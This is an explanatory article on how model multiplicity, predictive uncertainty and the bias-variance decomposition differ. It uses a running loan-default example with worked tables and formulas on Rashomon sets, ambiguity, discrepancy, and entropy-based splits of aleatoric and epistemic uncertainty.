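# How model multiplicity differs from predictive uncertainty and from the bias-variance decomposition

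## Training a model, and three reasons to doubt its prediction

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer derives from past cases and applies to new ones. Lenders use such rules to predict who will default, courts to predict who will reoffend, and hospitals to predict what disease a scan shows. Any single prediction may be wrong, and researchers have several ways to describe how much to trust it. *Model multiplicity* is the existence of models that perform equally well but differ in some way that matters, such as their prediction for a particular person. *Predictive uncertainty* is doubt about the outcome, either because the outcome is partly random or because the data provide too little information about it. The *bias-variance decomposition* is a formula that splits the average error of a training procedure into parts. One part, variance, measures how much the predictions for one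 person change when the procedure is run again on different data.

Researchers often measure all three with the same experiments, and their names are easily confused. A single loan application is enough to introduce the terms needed to distinguish them.

### From past loans to a yes or no

A lender wants to predict whether loan applicants will default. Each applicant has a set of *features*, together written x, such as income, existing debts and missed payments in the past two years. The *outcome*, y, is 1 if the applicant defaults and 0 if she repays. On the day of the decision, the lender knows x but not y. A *model*, f, is any function that turns x into a prediction of y. If f(x) = 1, the model predicts default and the lender rejects the application.

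The textbook chapter *Classification* states two assumptions behind this setup, that the population is a fixed probability distribution over pairs (x, y) and that the prediction does not affect the outcome. Real decisions can violate the second assumption. For example, a school that predicts a student will drop out may offer help, and the student may stay because of it.

The lender also has records of, say, 10,000 past loans with known outcomes. The computer derives the model from 8,000 of them, the *training data*, and the lender holds back the other 2,000 as *test data*. The usual assumption, stated in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), is that all the records are independent draws from the same unknown distribution.

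Before training, the developer decides what kinds of model to consider at all. That set is the *hypothesis class*. It might contain every model that adds up the features with some set of weights, or every decision tree that asks at most ten questions. Training then searches the class for a model with a low *loss*, a number that records how bad a prediction was. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Two averages of it matter:

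- the average loss on a sample of n records, L̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ);
- the average loss in the population, L(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where E stands for the average over everybody who might apply.

The lender cares about L(f) but can only compute L̂(f), and the two can differ greatly. For example, a lookup table that stored the outcome of every training record and predicted repayment for everybody else would make almost no mistakes on the training data but would be useless for new applicants. The lender therefore holds back the test data. Because these data are not used in training, the average loss on them is a fair estimate of L(f), though it still has sampling error. If a model is right for 80% of the population, its accuracy on 2,000 test loans has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 79% or 81% would not be surprising.

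Many models compute a *risk score* between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance of default, which the lender compares with a *threshold* to decide whether to lend. The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If turning away a good borrower costs the lender 1 unit and lending to a defaulter costs 4, then for an applicant whose chance of default is p, rejection costs (1 − p) × 1 on average and acceptance costs p × 4, so rejection is cheaper when p exceeds 0.2. In general, the threshold is the cost of a false positive (here, a wrongly predicted default) divided by the sum of the two costs, which is the rule *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses in its experiments. With equal costs, the threshold is one half.

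A threshold can also turn a small difference in risk scores into a different decision. If two models score an applicant at 0.49 and 0.51 and the threshold is 0.5, she gets the loan under one model but not the other.

### The best possible predictor

Suppose that 1,000 people in the population have the same features x and that 300 of them default. The probability of default given x is then p = 0.3. Nothing in x separates the 300 from the other 700, so every model has to make the same prediction for all 1,000. Predicting repayment is wrong for 300 people and predicting default is wrong for 700, so repayment is the better prediction if the two errors are equally bad.

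The *Bayes-optimal predictor* predicts 1 for every x where p is above one half and 0 elsewhere. No model that uses the same features can have a lower average loss, but this predictor still makes mistakes. Its chance of error for a person is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is zero only where the features completely determine the outcome. It is also optimal only for these features. If the lender knew who was about to lose a job, the 1,000 people would fall into groups with different values of p, and the best predictor for the richer data could make fewer mistakes.

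No lender has the Bayes-optimal predictor. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 combinations, and 8,000 training records cover less than 1% of them, so most applicants have no group of identical past borrowers to count. Training has to fill the gaps by assuming a pattern, such as that risk rises steadily with debt. The hypothesis class may not contain the Bayes-optimal predictor.

### Seeds, bootstrap samples and ensembles

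The *training procedure* is all the steps that turn a sample of data into one model. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) mentions the choices of which features to include, which records to train on, what type of model to use and which random numbers to start from. Those random numbers depend on the *random seed*, a number that starts the computer's random number generator. In a neural network, for example, the seed can fix the initial values of the adjustable weights and the order in which training runs through the records. Changing only the seed, say from 17 to 18, produces a slightly different network, often with much the same accuracy. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) gives the seed as an example of an arbitrary choice, one whose effect a developer usually learns only by training the model and testing it.

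The training data also depend on chance. If the lender had opened a year later, different people would have applied, and the same recipe would have produced a different model. The lender cannot collect those other samples, but it can imitate them with a method that Efron (1979) proposed in *Bootstrap Methods*, which treats the observed sample as if it were the population. The lender draws n records at random from the n it has, putting each one back before the next draw, and computes the quantity of interest on this *bootstrap sample*. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results estimates how much the quantity would vary over real new samples. In one of Efron's examples, the variance of a sample's median, the method gives the correct answer for large samples, while an older technique that leaves out one record at a time fails.

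Because each record goes back into the pool after it is drawn, some appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given record is missing is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, about 37% for large n, so a bootstrap sample of 8,000 loans contains roughly 5,060 different ones. The lender trains a model on each sample, so 100 bootstrap samples give 100 models. Resampling can only reuse records already on file, so it can't supply cases like the applicant's if the lender has never lent to anyone similar.

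An *ensemble* is a set of models whose outputs a developer combines into one prediction, by letting them vote or by averaging their scores. In *bagging*, a method of the statistician Leo Breiman, each member trains on its own bootstrap sample and the majority decides. Cooper and colleagues add an option to abstain when the members split too evenly. The vote gives a prediction, often a better one than a single member would, and the split in the vote measures how much the members disagree.

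### One rejected applicant

A lender's model gives an applicant a risk score of 0.56, and the lender rejects her because the score is above the threshold of 0.5. She could ask at least three different questions about this prediction.

*Would another equally accurate model have accepted her?* This is the question of multiplicity. To answer it, the lender must first define "equally accurate" by setting a tolerance ε. If the best model in the hypothesis class errs on 20% of cases and ε is one percentage point, every model in the class that errs on at most 21% counts as equally accurate. Somebody must then search these models for one that predicts she will repay. If there is even one, the answer is yes, whether or not she would in fact have repaid. Black and colleagues treat a yes as a problem of justification, because it is unclear why she should have to live with the model that rejected her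 if another was just as good.

She might instead ask how predictable default is for people with her features. The answer depends on p, not on what other models predict. Suppose 55 in 100 people with her features default. The Bayes-optimal predictor would then reject her too, and would be wrong about 45 in every 100 people like her. More loan records would not reduce that number, though new features might. However, the lender does not know that p is 0.55. It has an estimate of 0.56, which could be badly off if it has few records of similar borrowers. Predictive uncertainty includes both the randomness of default and the lender's uncertainty about p.

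Third, she can ask about variance, that is, whether the same procedure, run on another sample, would have led to the same prediction. The procedure stays fixed while the training data vary, along with the random seed if the procedure uses one. Cooper and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a widely studied set of records about reoffending named after a commercial risk score used in US courts. They fitted 100 logistic regression models, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability, to different resamples of the training data. All 100 predicted that one person in the test data would reoffend, but they split evenly on another person. If the researchers had picked one of the models at random to use in practice, the choice would not have affected the first person's prediction, but the second person's would have been a coin toss.

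### Why the questions run together

A data scientist at the lender would probably start on all three questions in the same way, by training 100 models with different seeds and bootstrap samples, running the applicant's features through each, and counting the predictions. Suppose 62 models predict default and 38 predict repayment. Someone interested in multiplicity would discard the models that fall short of the tolerance and check whether the rest still disagree. Someone studying uncertainty would treat the 100 models as representative of all the models that the data leave plausible, and use their average score to estimate her risk. Someone interested in variance would take the 62 to 38 split as a sign of how unstable the training recipe is.

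The symbols for these quantities are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | a person's features | income, debts, missed payments |
| y | the outcome | 1 for default, 0 for repayment |
| f | a model | f(x) = 1 leads to rejection |
| p | the probability that y = 1 given x | the share of people with features x who default |
| q | the share of models, in a stated set, that predict 1 for x | 0.62 in the count above |
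| ε | the tolerance within which models count as equally good | one percentage point of error |

The share of people in the applicant's group who default, p, differs from the share of models that predict default, q, though the two are easy to confuse because both are numbers between 0 and 1 attached to the same applicant. When trained on a great many records, nearly every model might predict default for a group in which 55 in 100 people default. Then q is close to 1 while p is still 0.55.

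The value of q also depends on which models one counts. Ganesh and colleagues point out that training many models does not guarantee that each is good enough to belong in a study of multiplicity, though the weaker ones remain useful for measuring uncertainty. A sample can also miss models that do belong. Bayesian methods give each model a probability given the data, and a researcher can sample models according to those probabilities and count their conflicts. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) notes that such a sample will not contain every competing model, so the count may understate how much equally good models can disagree. Variance also depends on what one includes. By convention its average runs over all possible training sets of a given size, but *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) explains that it can also run over random initial weights or a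 fixed list of finished models.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Cooper and colleagues use "arbitrariness" to mean something close to variance, where a prediction flips from one training sample to the next. Black and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if the developer made it without thought, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice, and they contrast this with a decision deliberately left to chance. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical images, applies the word to patients whose result depends on which of several equally accurate models a hospital happens to use. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, has "uncertainty" in its title, but the experiment varied the choice between equally good models, by randomly assigning which of two equally accurate models' scores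 a reviewer saw.

Ganesh and colleagues compare multiplicity, uncertainty and variance using formulas, and conclude that the interplay between them "remains complex". In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found that even a large number of similarly accurate models can disagree little in their predictions for individual inmates.

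## Model multiplicity: equally good models that disagree

The same data can support many good models. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories.

One of Breiman's examples is linear regression, which predicts a quantity by adding up weighted variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and usually many of the resulting equations fit within 1% of the best one. Breiman wrote out three such equations. Together they use fourteen variables, and only one of these appears in more than one equation, so an analyst would get three different answers about which variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about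 the same test error.

Breiman worried mostly about the conclusions people draw from a model. Marx, Calmon and Ustun asked what multiplicity means for the people a model classifies. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), they introduced the term predictive multiplicity, proposed ways to measure it, and computed the measures exactly for linear classifiers. On recidivism data, they found competing models with sharply conflicting predictions.

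### The Rashomon set

Let F be the hypothesis class and f₀ the *baseline*, the model in F with the lowest average loss on the data. For a tolerance ε, the *Rashomon set* is

R(ε) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f₀) + ε },

or every model in the class whose average loss is at most ε above the baseline's. Some researchers call it the ε-level set or the set of competing models.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines the set of good models relative to a reference model, which need not be the best one. The reference could be a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict injury severity. The set then contains every model that performs at most ε worse than the flowchart, including any that perform better.

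### Ambiguity and discrepancy for ten people

*Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one model in the Rashomon set contradicts the baseline. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of people for whom any one model in the set contradicts it. Writing 1[…] for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, for n people:

- ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]
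- discrepancy = max (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

Both maximums are taken over the models f in R(ε), and the formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum. Discrepancy is never larger than ambiguity, because discrepancy compares the baseline with one model for everybody, while ambiguity can compare it with a different model for each person.

Suppose a lender has ten past borrowers and a class of just four models. As before, 1 stands for default.

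| Person | Outcome y | f₀ (baseline) | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Models that contradict f₀ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | f₃ |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | f₂ |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f₁, f₂, f₃ |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | f₁ |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | f₃ |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
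| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Errors | | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | |

With ε = 0.1, one extra error in ten is acceptable, so all four models are in the Rashomon set. For each of persons 3 to 7, at least one model contradicts the baseline, so ambiguity is 5/10. Replacing f₀ with f₁ or f₂ would change two predictions and replacing it with f₃ would change three, so discrepancy is 3/10. The lender could therefore change at most three decisions by switching models, even though five people could each point to a good model that would have classified them differently. With ε = 0, f₃ drops out of the set, so ambiguity falls to 3/10 and discrepancy to 2/10.

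Person 10 defaulted, although all four models predicted that she would repay. She counts as a case without multiplicity because the measures depend only on whether the models disagree, not on whether they are right.

Two yes-or-no models disagree about a person only when one is right and the other is wrong, so the share of people they disagree on can't exceed the sum of their error rates. For f₀ and f₃, that limit is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. When loss is the error rate, discrepancy is therefore at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε, so an accurate baseline keeps it low. Ambiguity has no such limit, because a different model can contradict the baseline for each person.

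Two models can also agree on every yes or no while giving very different risk scores. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) describe two models that perform almost equally well and classify everybody the same way, yet one gives a person a risk of 9.3% and the other 40.0%. They define the *viable prediction range* as the range from the lowest to the highest score that any model in the Rashomon set gives a person. If the four models above scored person 5 at 0.58, 0.46, 0.41 and 0.37, her range would be 0.37 to 0.58, which includes the lender's threshold of 0.5. They also adapt ambiguity and discrepancy to scores by counting a conflict whenever a person's score differs between models by at least δ. The user has to choose δ, because a difference of five percentage points may matter in a hospital and be irrelevant elsewhere.

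### What the amount of multiplicity depends on

All these numbers depend on the hypothesis class. Suppose the lender's class contained every possible function of the features, and no two of the ten borrowers had the same features. The class would then include a function that differs from the baseline only in its prediction for one borrower. That function makes at most one more error than the baseline, so with ε = 0.1 it belongs to the Rashomon set. The same is true for each borrower, so ambiguity would be 100%. With 2,000 test loans, a tolerance of 0.05 percentage points would be enough to produce the same result. High ambiguity therefore means little unless the class contains only models that somebody might sensibly use.

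Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest choosing ε to reflect the uncertainty in the baseline's own performance, which a developer can estimate by bootstrap. For the lender in the previous section, whose measured accuracy had a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, that would suggest an ε of roughly one point. Raising ε can only add models to the set, so ambiguity can't fall, but it may soon stop rising. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which compares sources of randomness in training, reports ambiguity of up to about 50% that levelled off at moderate values of ε. In the same experiments, sources of randomness that produced larger Rashomon sets did not necessarily produce higher ambiguity. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree, as Singh and Castillo also found in Catalan prisons.

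The set also changes with the performance measure. In the table, f₂ makes two errors, as many as the baseline f₀. But suppose, as in the earlier example, that lending to a defaulter costs the lender 4 units and turning away a good borrower costs 1. The total cost is then 5 units for f₀ and f₁, 8 for f₂ and 9 for f₃, or 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 units per borrower. With a tolerance of 0.1 units per borrower, only f₀ and f₁ remain in the set, and ambiguity drops from 5/10 to 2/10. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, point out that the usual notation for the set omits the loss function and the dataset, although the set depends on both. Ganesh and colleagues propose a more general definition, in which models count as equally good if they perform similarly on several measures at once, each with its own tolerance.

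It also matters whether "equally good" refers to a sample or to the population. Fisher and colleagues define a population version of the set with L(f), the average loss over everybody who might apply. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) note in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* that nobody can compute that set in practice. Researchers therefore use a sample, which may be the training data or the test data. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses errors on test data to select the models that are good enough. *Data as a Lever* (2025) uses training loss to select them, then counts conflicts on the test data.

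Semenova and colleagues prove that, for sets of models defined by a fixed ceiling on the loss, a given model in the sample version of the set very probably also belongs to a slightly larger population version. This result applies to a model chosen in advance. The guarantee is weaker for a model found by searching through thousands for one that reverses a particular decision, because some of the models that the search finds will have done well on the sample by luck.

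None of these definitions assigns probabilities to the models in a Rashomon set. Ambiguity depends only on whether a contradicting model exists, so a model that no developer would ever train counts as much as one that most developers would end up with. Variance instead averages over the models that a training procedure tends to produce. To say that 62% of the good models reject an applicant, one has to decide how to count them. Counting each model once can give a different value of q than counting it in proportion to how often training produces it. If the models have continuous parameters, the set is usually infinite, and counting each model once has no clear meaning.

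### Differences inside the model, and where they come from

Breiman's three regression equations use different variables, but he does not say whether their predictions differ. Black and colleagues call this *procedural multiplicity*, meaning that equally accurate models work differently inside. They cite two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every person in the data, although one based its decisions on gender and the other on income and tax payments. An applicant would care about that difference even though both models gave her the same result. Predictive multiplicity is a special case of procedural multiplicity, since two models can't give the same person different predictions unless they differ inside. Two models with different decision rules disagree about some possible applicant, but the data won't show the disagreement unless it includes someone like that.

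The alternative models come from developers' choices, which Ganesh and colleagues sort by what the developer knew. A choice is *intentional* if the developer understands its effect and wants it, such as picking a simpler type of model so that people can read it. It is *conventional* if the developer follows habit or convenience, such as copying popular settings without checking whether they suit the task. It is *arbitrary* if nobody can predict its effect before training, as with the random seed. Most real choices mix these types. Conventional choices can also make models more alike. If many lenders copy the same settings, all of them may reject the same applicant.

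Black and colleagues use "arbitrary" differently, to mean a choice that nobody thought about. Copying a popular setting without thinking is arbitrary in their sense but conventional in the scheme of Ganesh and colleagues. A seed that a developer picked after careful comparison is arbitrary in that scheme, because nobody could have known its effect in advance, but not in Black and colleagues' sense, because the choice was deliberate.

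Suppose 100 seeds give 100 equally accurate models, and 62 of them reject the applicant. One developer keeps whichever seed the software happened to use. Another compares all 100, finds no reason to prefer any of them, and draws one by lot. The applicant may face a 62% chance of rejection either way, but only the second developer can explain why chance decided. Black and colleagues mention public housing as a case where a lottery among equally needy applicants is justifiable. Ganesh and colleagues note that deliberate randomness can also help when one model would otherwise shut the same people out everywhere. Singh and Castillo add that the people involved often view such randomness unfavourably.

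### Finding the models

A computer can list the entire Rashomon set for a few hypothesis classes made up of separate, countable options, such as decision trees with few branches. For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues searched directly for the good model that reverses the most predictions, without listing the set. They used integer programming, a type of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers.

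Watson-Daniels and colleagues also search directly, one person at a time. They first train a baseline logistic regression. To see how low a particular applicant's score could go, they retrain the model with her score constrained to be at most, for example, 0.50, then 0.45, then 0.40. Each run gives the lowest-loss model that satisfies the constraint. If its loss is within ε of the baseline's, a good model could give her a score that low. When loss is the performance measure, a suitable grid of scores gives the exact ambiguity. With other measures, the method gives a lower bound, because training minimizes loss and may miss the models that do best on those measures.

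For neural networks and other complex model classes, developers usually have to sample, training many models with different seeds, settings or data and keeping those within ε of the best. Such a sample can understate disagreement. If 500 sampled models all reject an applicant, the next one might accept her. Ambiguity, discrepancy and the width of the score range are all maximums over the set, so adding a model can raise them but never lower them. Training also minimizes loss without searching for models that would reverse a decision.

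Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, tested how much ambiguity a sample of models misses. They used three small datasets for which the TreeFarms algorithm could list every sparse decision tree within the tolerance. The data covered reoffending (a version of COMPAS with 6,907 people), students dropping out (2,828) and income in the European Social Survey (1,107). On COMPAS, the full list had more than two million trees and an ambiguity of 0.5204. A sample of only 500 trees, trained with varied settings on bootstrap samples, had an ambiguity of 0.4799, about 92% of the true figure. On the other two datasets, the sample's ambiguity was also fairly close to the true figure and, as it must be, below it.

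The sampled models also have to vary in the right way. In a test with artificial data, the researchers made the outcome random, with even odds, in a region containing half of all cases. They then trained 10,000 trees on the same 8,000 cases, varying only the settings and seeds, and the trees agreed far too often in that region. Just 200 trees, each trained on a bootstrap sample of 800 cases, captured the disagreement much better. A third experiment used employment data from about 1.8 million people in California, with 253 trees per method. Ambiguity levelled off early as the set of trees grew, and trees trained on the same 7,000 cases showed the least conflict.

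The artificial data also show how accuracy on a sample can differ from accuracy in the population. Half of the cases are coin tosses and the other half are almost perfectly predictable, so no model can be right more than about 75% of the time in the long run. The best trained tree scored 78.2% on the test data, partly by luck, and the researchers used that score to decide which other trees were good enough.

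The tolerance, ε, was generous so that it could absorb such errors. In the employment experiment ε was 0.1 and the best tree was right for 77.6% of people, so a tree that was right for 67.6% still counted as equally good. Many developers would reject a tree that much worse, and a stricter ε could produce less ambiguity. In additional tests with neural networks and XGBoost, a method that combines many small trees, the tolerance was 0.02, and varying the data again revealed more conflict.

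Frohnapfel and colleagues want people who use such systems to see how divided the models are about each individual, and propose this as a way to meet the EU AI Act's accuracy rules. They define the *conflict ratio* as the smaller of q and 1 − q, which is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. Sampling error is less predictable here than for ambiguity. Sampling overestimated the number of people whose conflict ratio exceeded a cut-off above zero on the COMPAS and student data, and tended to underestimate it on the survey data. One reason is that TreeFarms counts every tree once, whereas ordinary training produces some trees much more often than others. A conflict ratio of zero in a sample is also weak evidence of agreement, since the sample may lack the model that disagrees. The comparison with a complete list covers only sparse decision trees. No such list exists for neural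 networks, so it is unclear how much a sample of those would miss.

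## Predictive uncertainty: what is random and what is unknown

Person 10 in the table of borrowers defaulted although every model predicted repayment. Predictive uncertainty, the doubt about the outcome itself, can be high even when all the models agree about a person.

Researchers usually divide predictive uncertainty into two parts. *Noise*, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the randomness that remains in the outcome given the features. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing the best predictor, and more information could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, give the example of someone who speaks no Swahili and may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as she is about how a coin will land. A dictionary would remove her doubt about the word, but it would not help her predict the coin toss.

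Even if the lender knew that the true default rate among people like the rejected applicant was 55%, it would not know whether she would default. The uncertainty that remains is noise. The lender's uncertainty about whether its own estimate of 0.56 is right is epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman name two sources of epistemic uncertainty: the hypothesis class may not contain the Bayes-optimal predictor, and training on limited data may not find the best model in the class.

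They concede that the distinction may not matter to someone who must decide immediately. But it matters if the lender can wait, pass the case to a loan officer or collect more records, because more records reduce only the epistemic part.

### Splitting the uncertainty with a set of models

The lender doesn't know p, so it has to estimate both parts from its models. Suppose M models fit the past loans well and give the applicant risk scores s₁, …, s_M, with average s̄. For simplicity, each model has equal weight, though a Bayesian would weight each by its probability given the data.

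A common measure of doubt is *entropy*, H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s). It is 0 bits when s is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at s = 0.5. The entropy of the average score splits into two terms:

H(s̄) = (1/M) Σ H(sₘ) + I

Researchers usually read the average entropy of the models as noise and the remainder, I, as epistemic uncertainty. I is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the model, which is how much, on average, learning which model is right would reduce the doubt about the outcome. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, trace this reading to Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis of 2016. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome splits in the same way:

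s̄(1 − s̄) = (1/M) Σ sₘ(1 − sₘ) + (1/M) Σ (sₘ − s̄)²

The last term is the variance of the scores across the models. The table applies both formulas to two pairs of models.

| | Scores 0.9 and 0.1 | Scores 0.5 and 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy (noise) | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
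| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average variance (noise) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the scores (epistemic) | 0.16 | 0 |

A lender that saw only the average could not tell the two cases apart. In the left column, the models can't both be right, and more data might show which is closer to the truth. In the right column, both models give the applicant a 50% chance, so there is no disagreement to resolve.

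Mutual information also measures how much the outcome would reveal about the models. If the applicant in the left column defaults, the odds become nine to one that the model with the score of 0.9 was right. Uncertainty about which model is right then falls by 0.53 bits, from 1 bit to 0.47.

Entropy and variance don't always rank cases the same way. Scores of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same variance as scores of 0.8 and 1.0, which is 0.01. But the mutual information is about 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.11 for the second, because entropy changes faster near 0 and 1.

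Some researchers want a measure other than mutual information. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that has ruled out every score for a person except 0 and 1. Mutual information is then at its maximum of 1 bit, because the two remaining models disagree completely. Other researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain possible. By their definition it is close to zero here, and it would be highest if every score from 0 to 1 were still equally plausible, when mutual information is only 0.28 bits. Others represent ignorance by a set of probabilities, a *credal set*, without averaging over it.

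### Noise depends on the features

Of the 1,000 people with identical features, 300 default, so even the best prediction is wrong 30% of the time. Now suppose the lender also learns which 250 of them work for employers that have announced layoffs. Of these 250, 225 default, compared with 75 of the other 750. The Bayes-optimal predictor now predicts default for the 250 and repayment for the rest, so it is wrong about 25 + 75 = 100 people, or 10%.

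The variance of the outcome was 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Within each of the new groups, whose default rates are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.09. The remaining 0.12 was noise while the lender didn't know about the layoffs, and is now a predictable difference between the two groups. The world is no less random than before, but the lender knows more about each borrower.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore call the two kinds of uncertainty context-dependent. They add that extra features reduce noise but tend to increase epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

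The boundary is even less clear when a model can ask questions. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is uncertain how to answer a user. Given the conversation so far, the uncertainty is irreducible and counts as noise. But the chatbot could reduce it by asking a follow-up question, which makes it epistemic. They cite the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, who concluded that the label only indicates which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

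### Does a person have a true probability?

If the noise depends on the features, so does p. The statistician Philip Dawid surveyed what "individual risk" could mean and examined whether p would converge to the applicant's own true probability of default as the lender added more features.

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks what the risk is that a man called Sam will die within 12 months. The natural estimate is the proportion who die among people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking and so on, but it changes with the list of characteristics, and nothing in the data determines the right list. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. The matching group also shrinks as the list grows, until only Sam is left, so it would be hard to check whether the frequency approaches a limit. Dawid calls that hypothetical limit "deep" risk and sees little evidence that it exists.

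Sometimes two groups are equally reasonable to base an estimate on. To estimate the risk that a student named Karl fails a statistics exam, one could use the share of his other exams that he failed or the share of other students who fail statistics. These estimates will usually differ because they use different information.

Dawid concludes that a risk is always relative to an information base, meaning everything the forecaster takes into account. A risk of 0.3 for the 1,000 borrowers is right for a lender that doesn't know about the layoffs, and 0.9 or 0.1 is right for one that does. These answers are consistent because 0.9 for a quarter of the borrowers and 0.1 for the rest average to 0.3. Even if everything were determined in advance, so that full information would turn every risk into 0 or 1, a forecaster without that information could still correctly give a risk of 0.3. Dawid also denies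 that there are any objective individual risks against which to judge a forecast.

On this view, p describes a group of people with the same recorded features, and saying that an applicant "has" a 55% risk is shorthand for saying that they belong to a group where p is 55%. Someone who believes in objective chances could reply that Sam has a true risk that nobody can measure, but the lender could still only estimate risks relative to the information in its files.

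### The case against the two-way split

Bickford Smith, Kossen, Trollope and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that machine-learning researchers have attached too many meanings to the two terms. In the literature they find at least four quantities under the name of aleatoric uncertainty:

- the doubt a model would still have after unlimited data;
- the randomness in the process that produced the training data;
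- the randomness in the data on which somebody tests the model;
- the average entropy of the current models, as in the formula above.

Epistemic uncertainty can likewise mean the reduction in doubt that unlimited data would bring, the doubt about a model's parameters, or the mutual information.

These quantities can differ widely. Suppose the lender has few records and its two models give scores of 0.9 and 0.1, but half of the people with these features default. The formula gives 0.47 bits of noise and 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The true noise is 1 bit, and more data would remove none of the doubt about the outcome, because both scores would move to 0.5. Doubt about parameters can also mislead, because it may not affect predictions. If a dataset lists income twice, once in euros and once in cents, many combinations of the two weights give everyone the same score, even though no amount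 of data can determine the weights.

Bickford Smith and colleagues tested the mutual information in simulations that allowed exact Bayesian calculation and in which the model would find the true process given unlimited data. Starting from 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations, they compared the mutual information with the actual fall in entropy after unlimited data. The mutual information could be a poor estimate of that fall, though the error disappeared as the number of observations grew. It was better at estimating how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters. This may explain why it works well in active learning, where developers use it to choose which cases to label next.

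They propose starting from the decision and its loss, and defining the uncertainty of a set of beliefs as the expected loss of the best available action under those beliefs. The choice of loss then determines the measure of uncertainty, with squared loss giving the variance and logarithmic loss giving the entropy.

For the lender whose two mistakes cost 1 and 4 units, the uncertainty at a score of s is the smaller of 1 − s, the expected cost of rejection, and 4s, the expected cost of acceptance. It is largest at s = 0.2, at 0.8 units, and falls to 0.5 units at s = 0.5. Entropy and variance are both largest at s = 0.5.

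The same approach can show whether a disagreement between models matters to the decision:

- Suppose two equally plausible models give scores of 0.9 and 0.1. On the average score of 0.5, the lender rejects the applicant at an expected cost of 0.5 units. If it learned which model was right, it would reject her at a cost of 0.1 or accept her at a cost of 0.4, which averages 0.25. Resolving the disagreement would halve the expected cost.
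- With scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the lender rejects her at a cost of 0.4. If it learned which model was right, it would reject her either way, at a cost of 0.1 or 0.7, which again averages 0.4. The mutual information is about 0.3 bits, but resolving it would be worth nothing to this lender.

Which uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on the loss, the learning method and how the lender would collect new data. Bickford Smith and colleagues define the *expected uncertainty reduction* relative to all three. Their definition is also difficult to apply because nobody knows the true process that will produce the new data. The developer must simulate it with the model whose reliability is in question, and the errors are likely to be larger when the simulation runs further ahead. They therefore recommend estimating the effect of a limited number of new records and giving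 less attention to the split that unlimited data would produce.

### Reducible by what?

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, has since sharpened part of this criticism by proving that two common claims about epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. The claims are that it equals the mutual information and that it is the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more training data.

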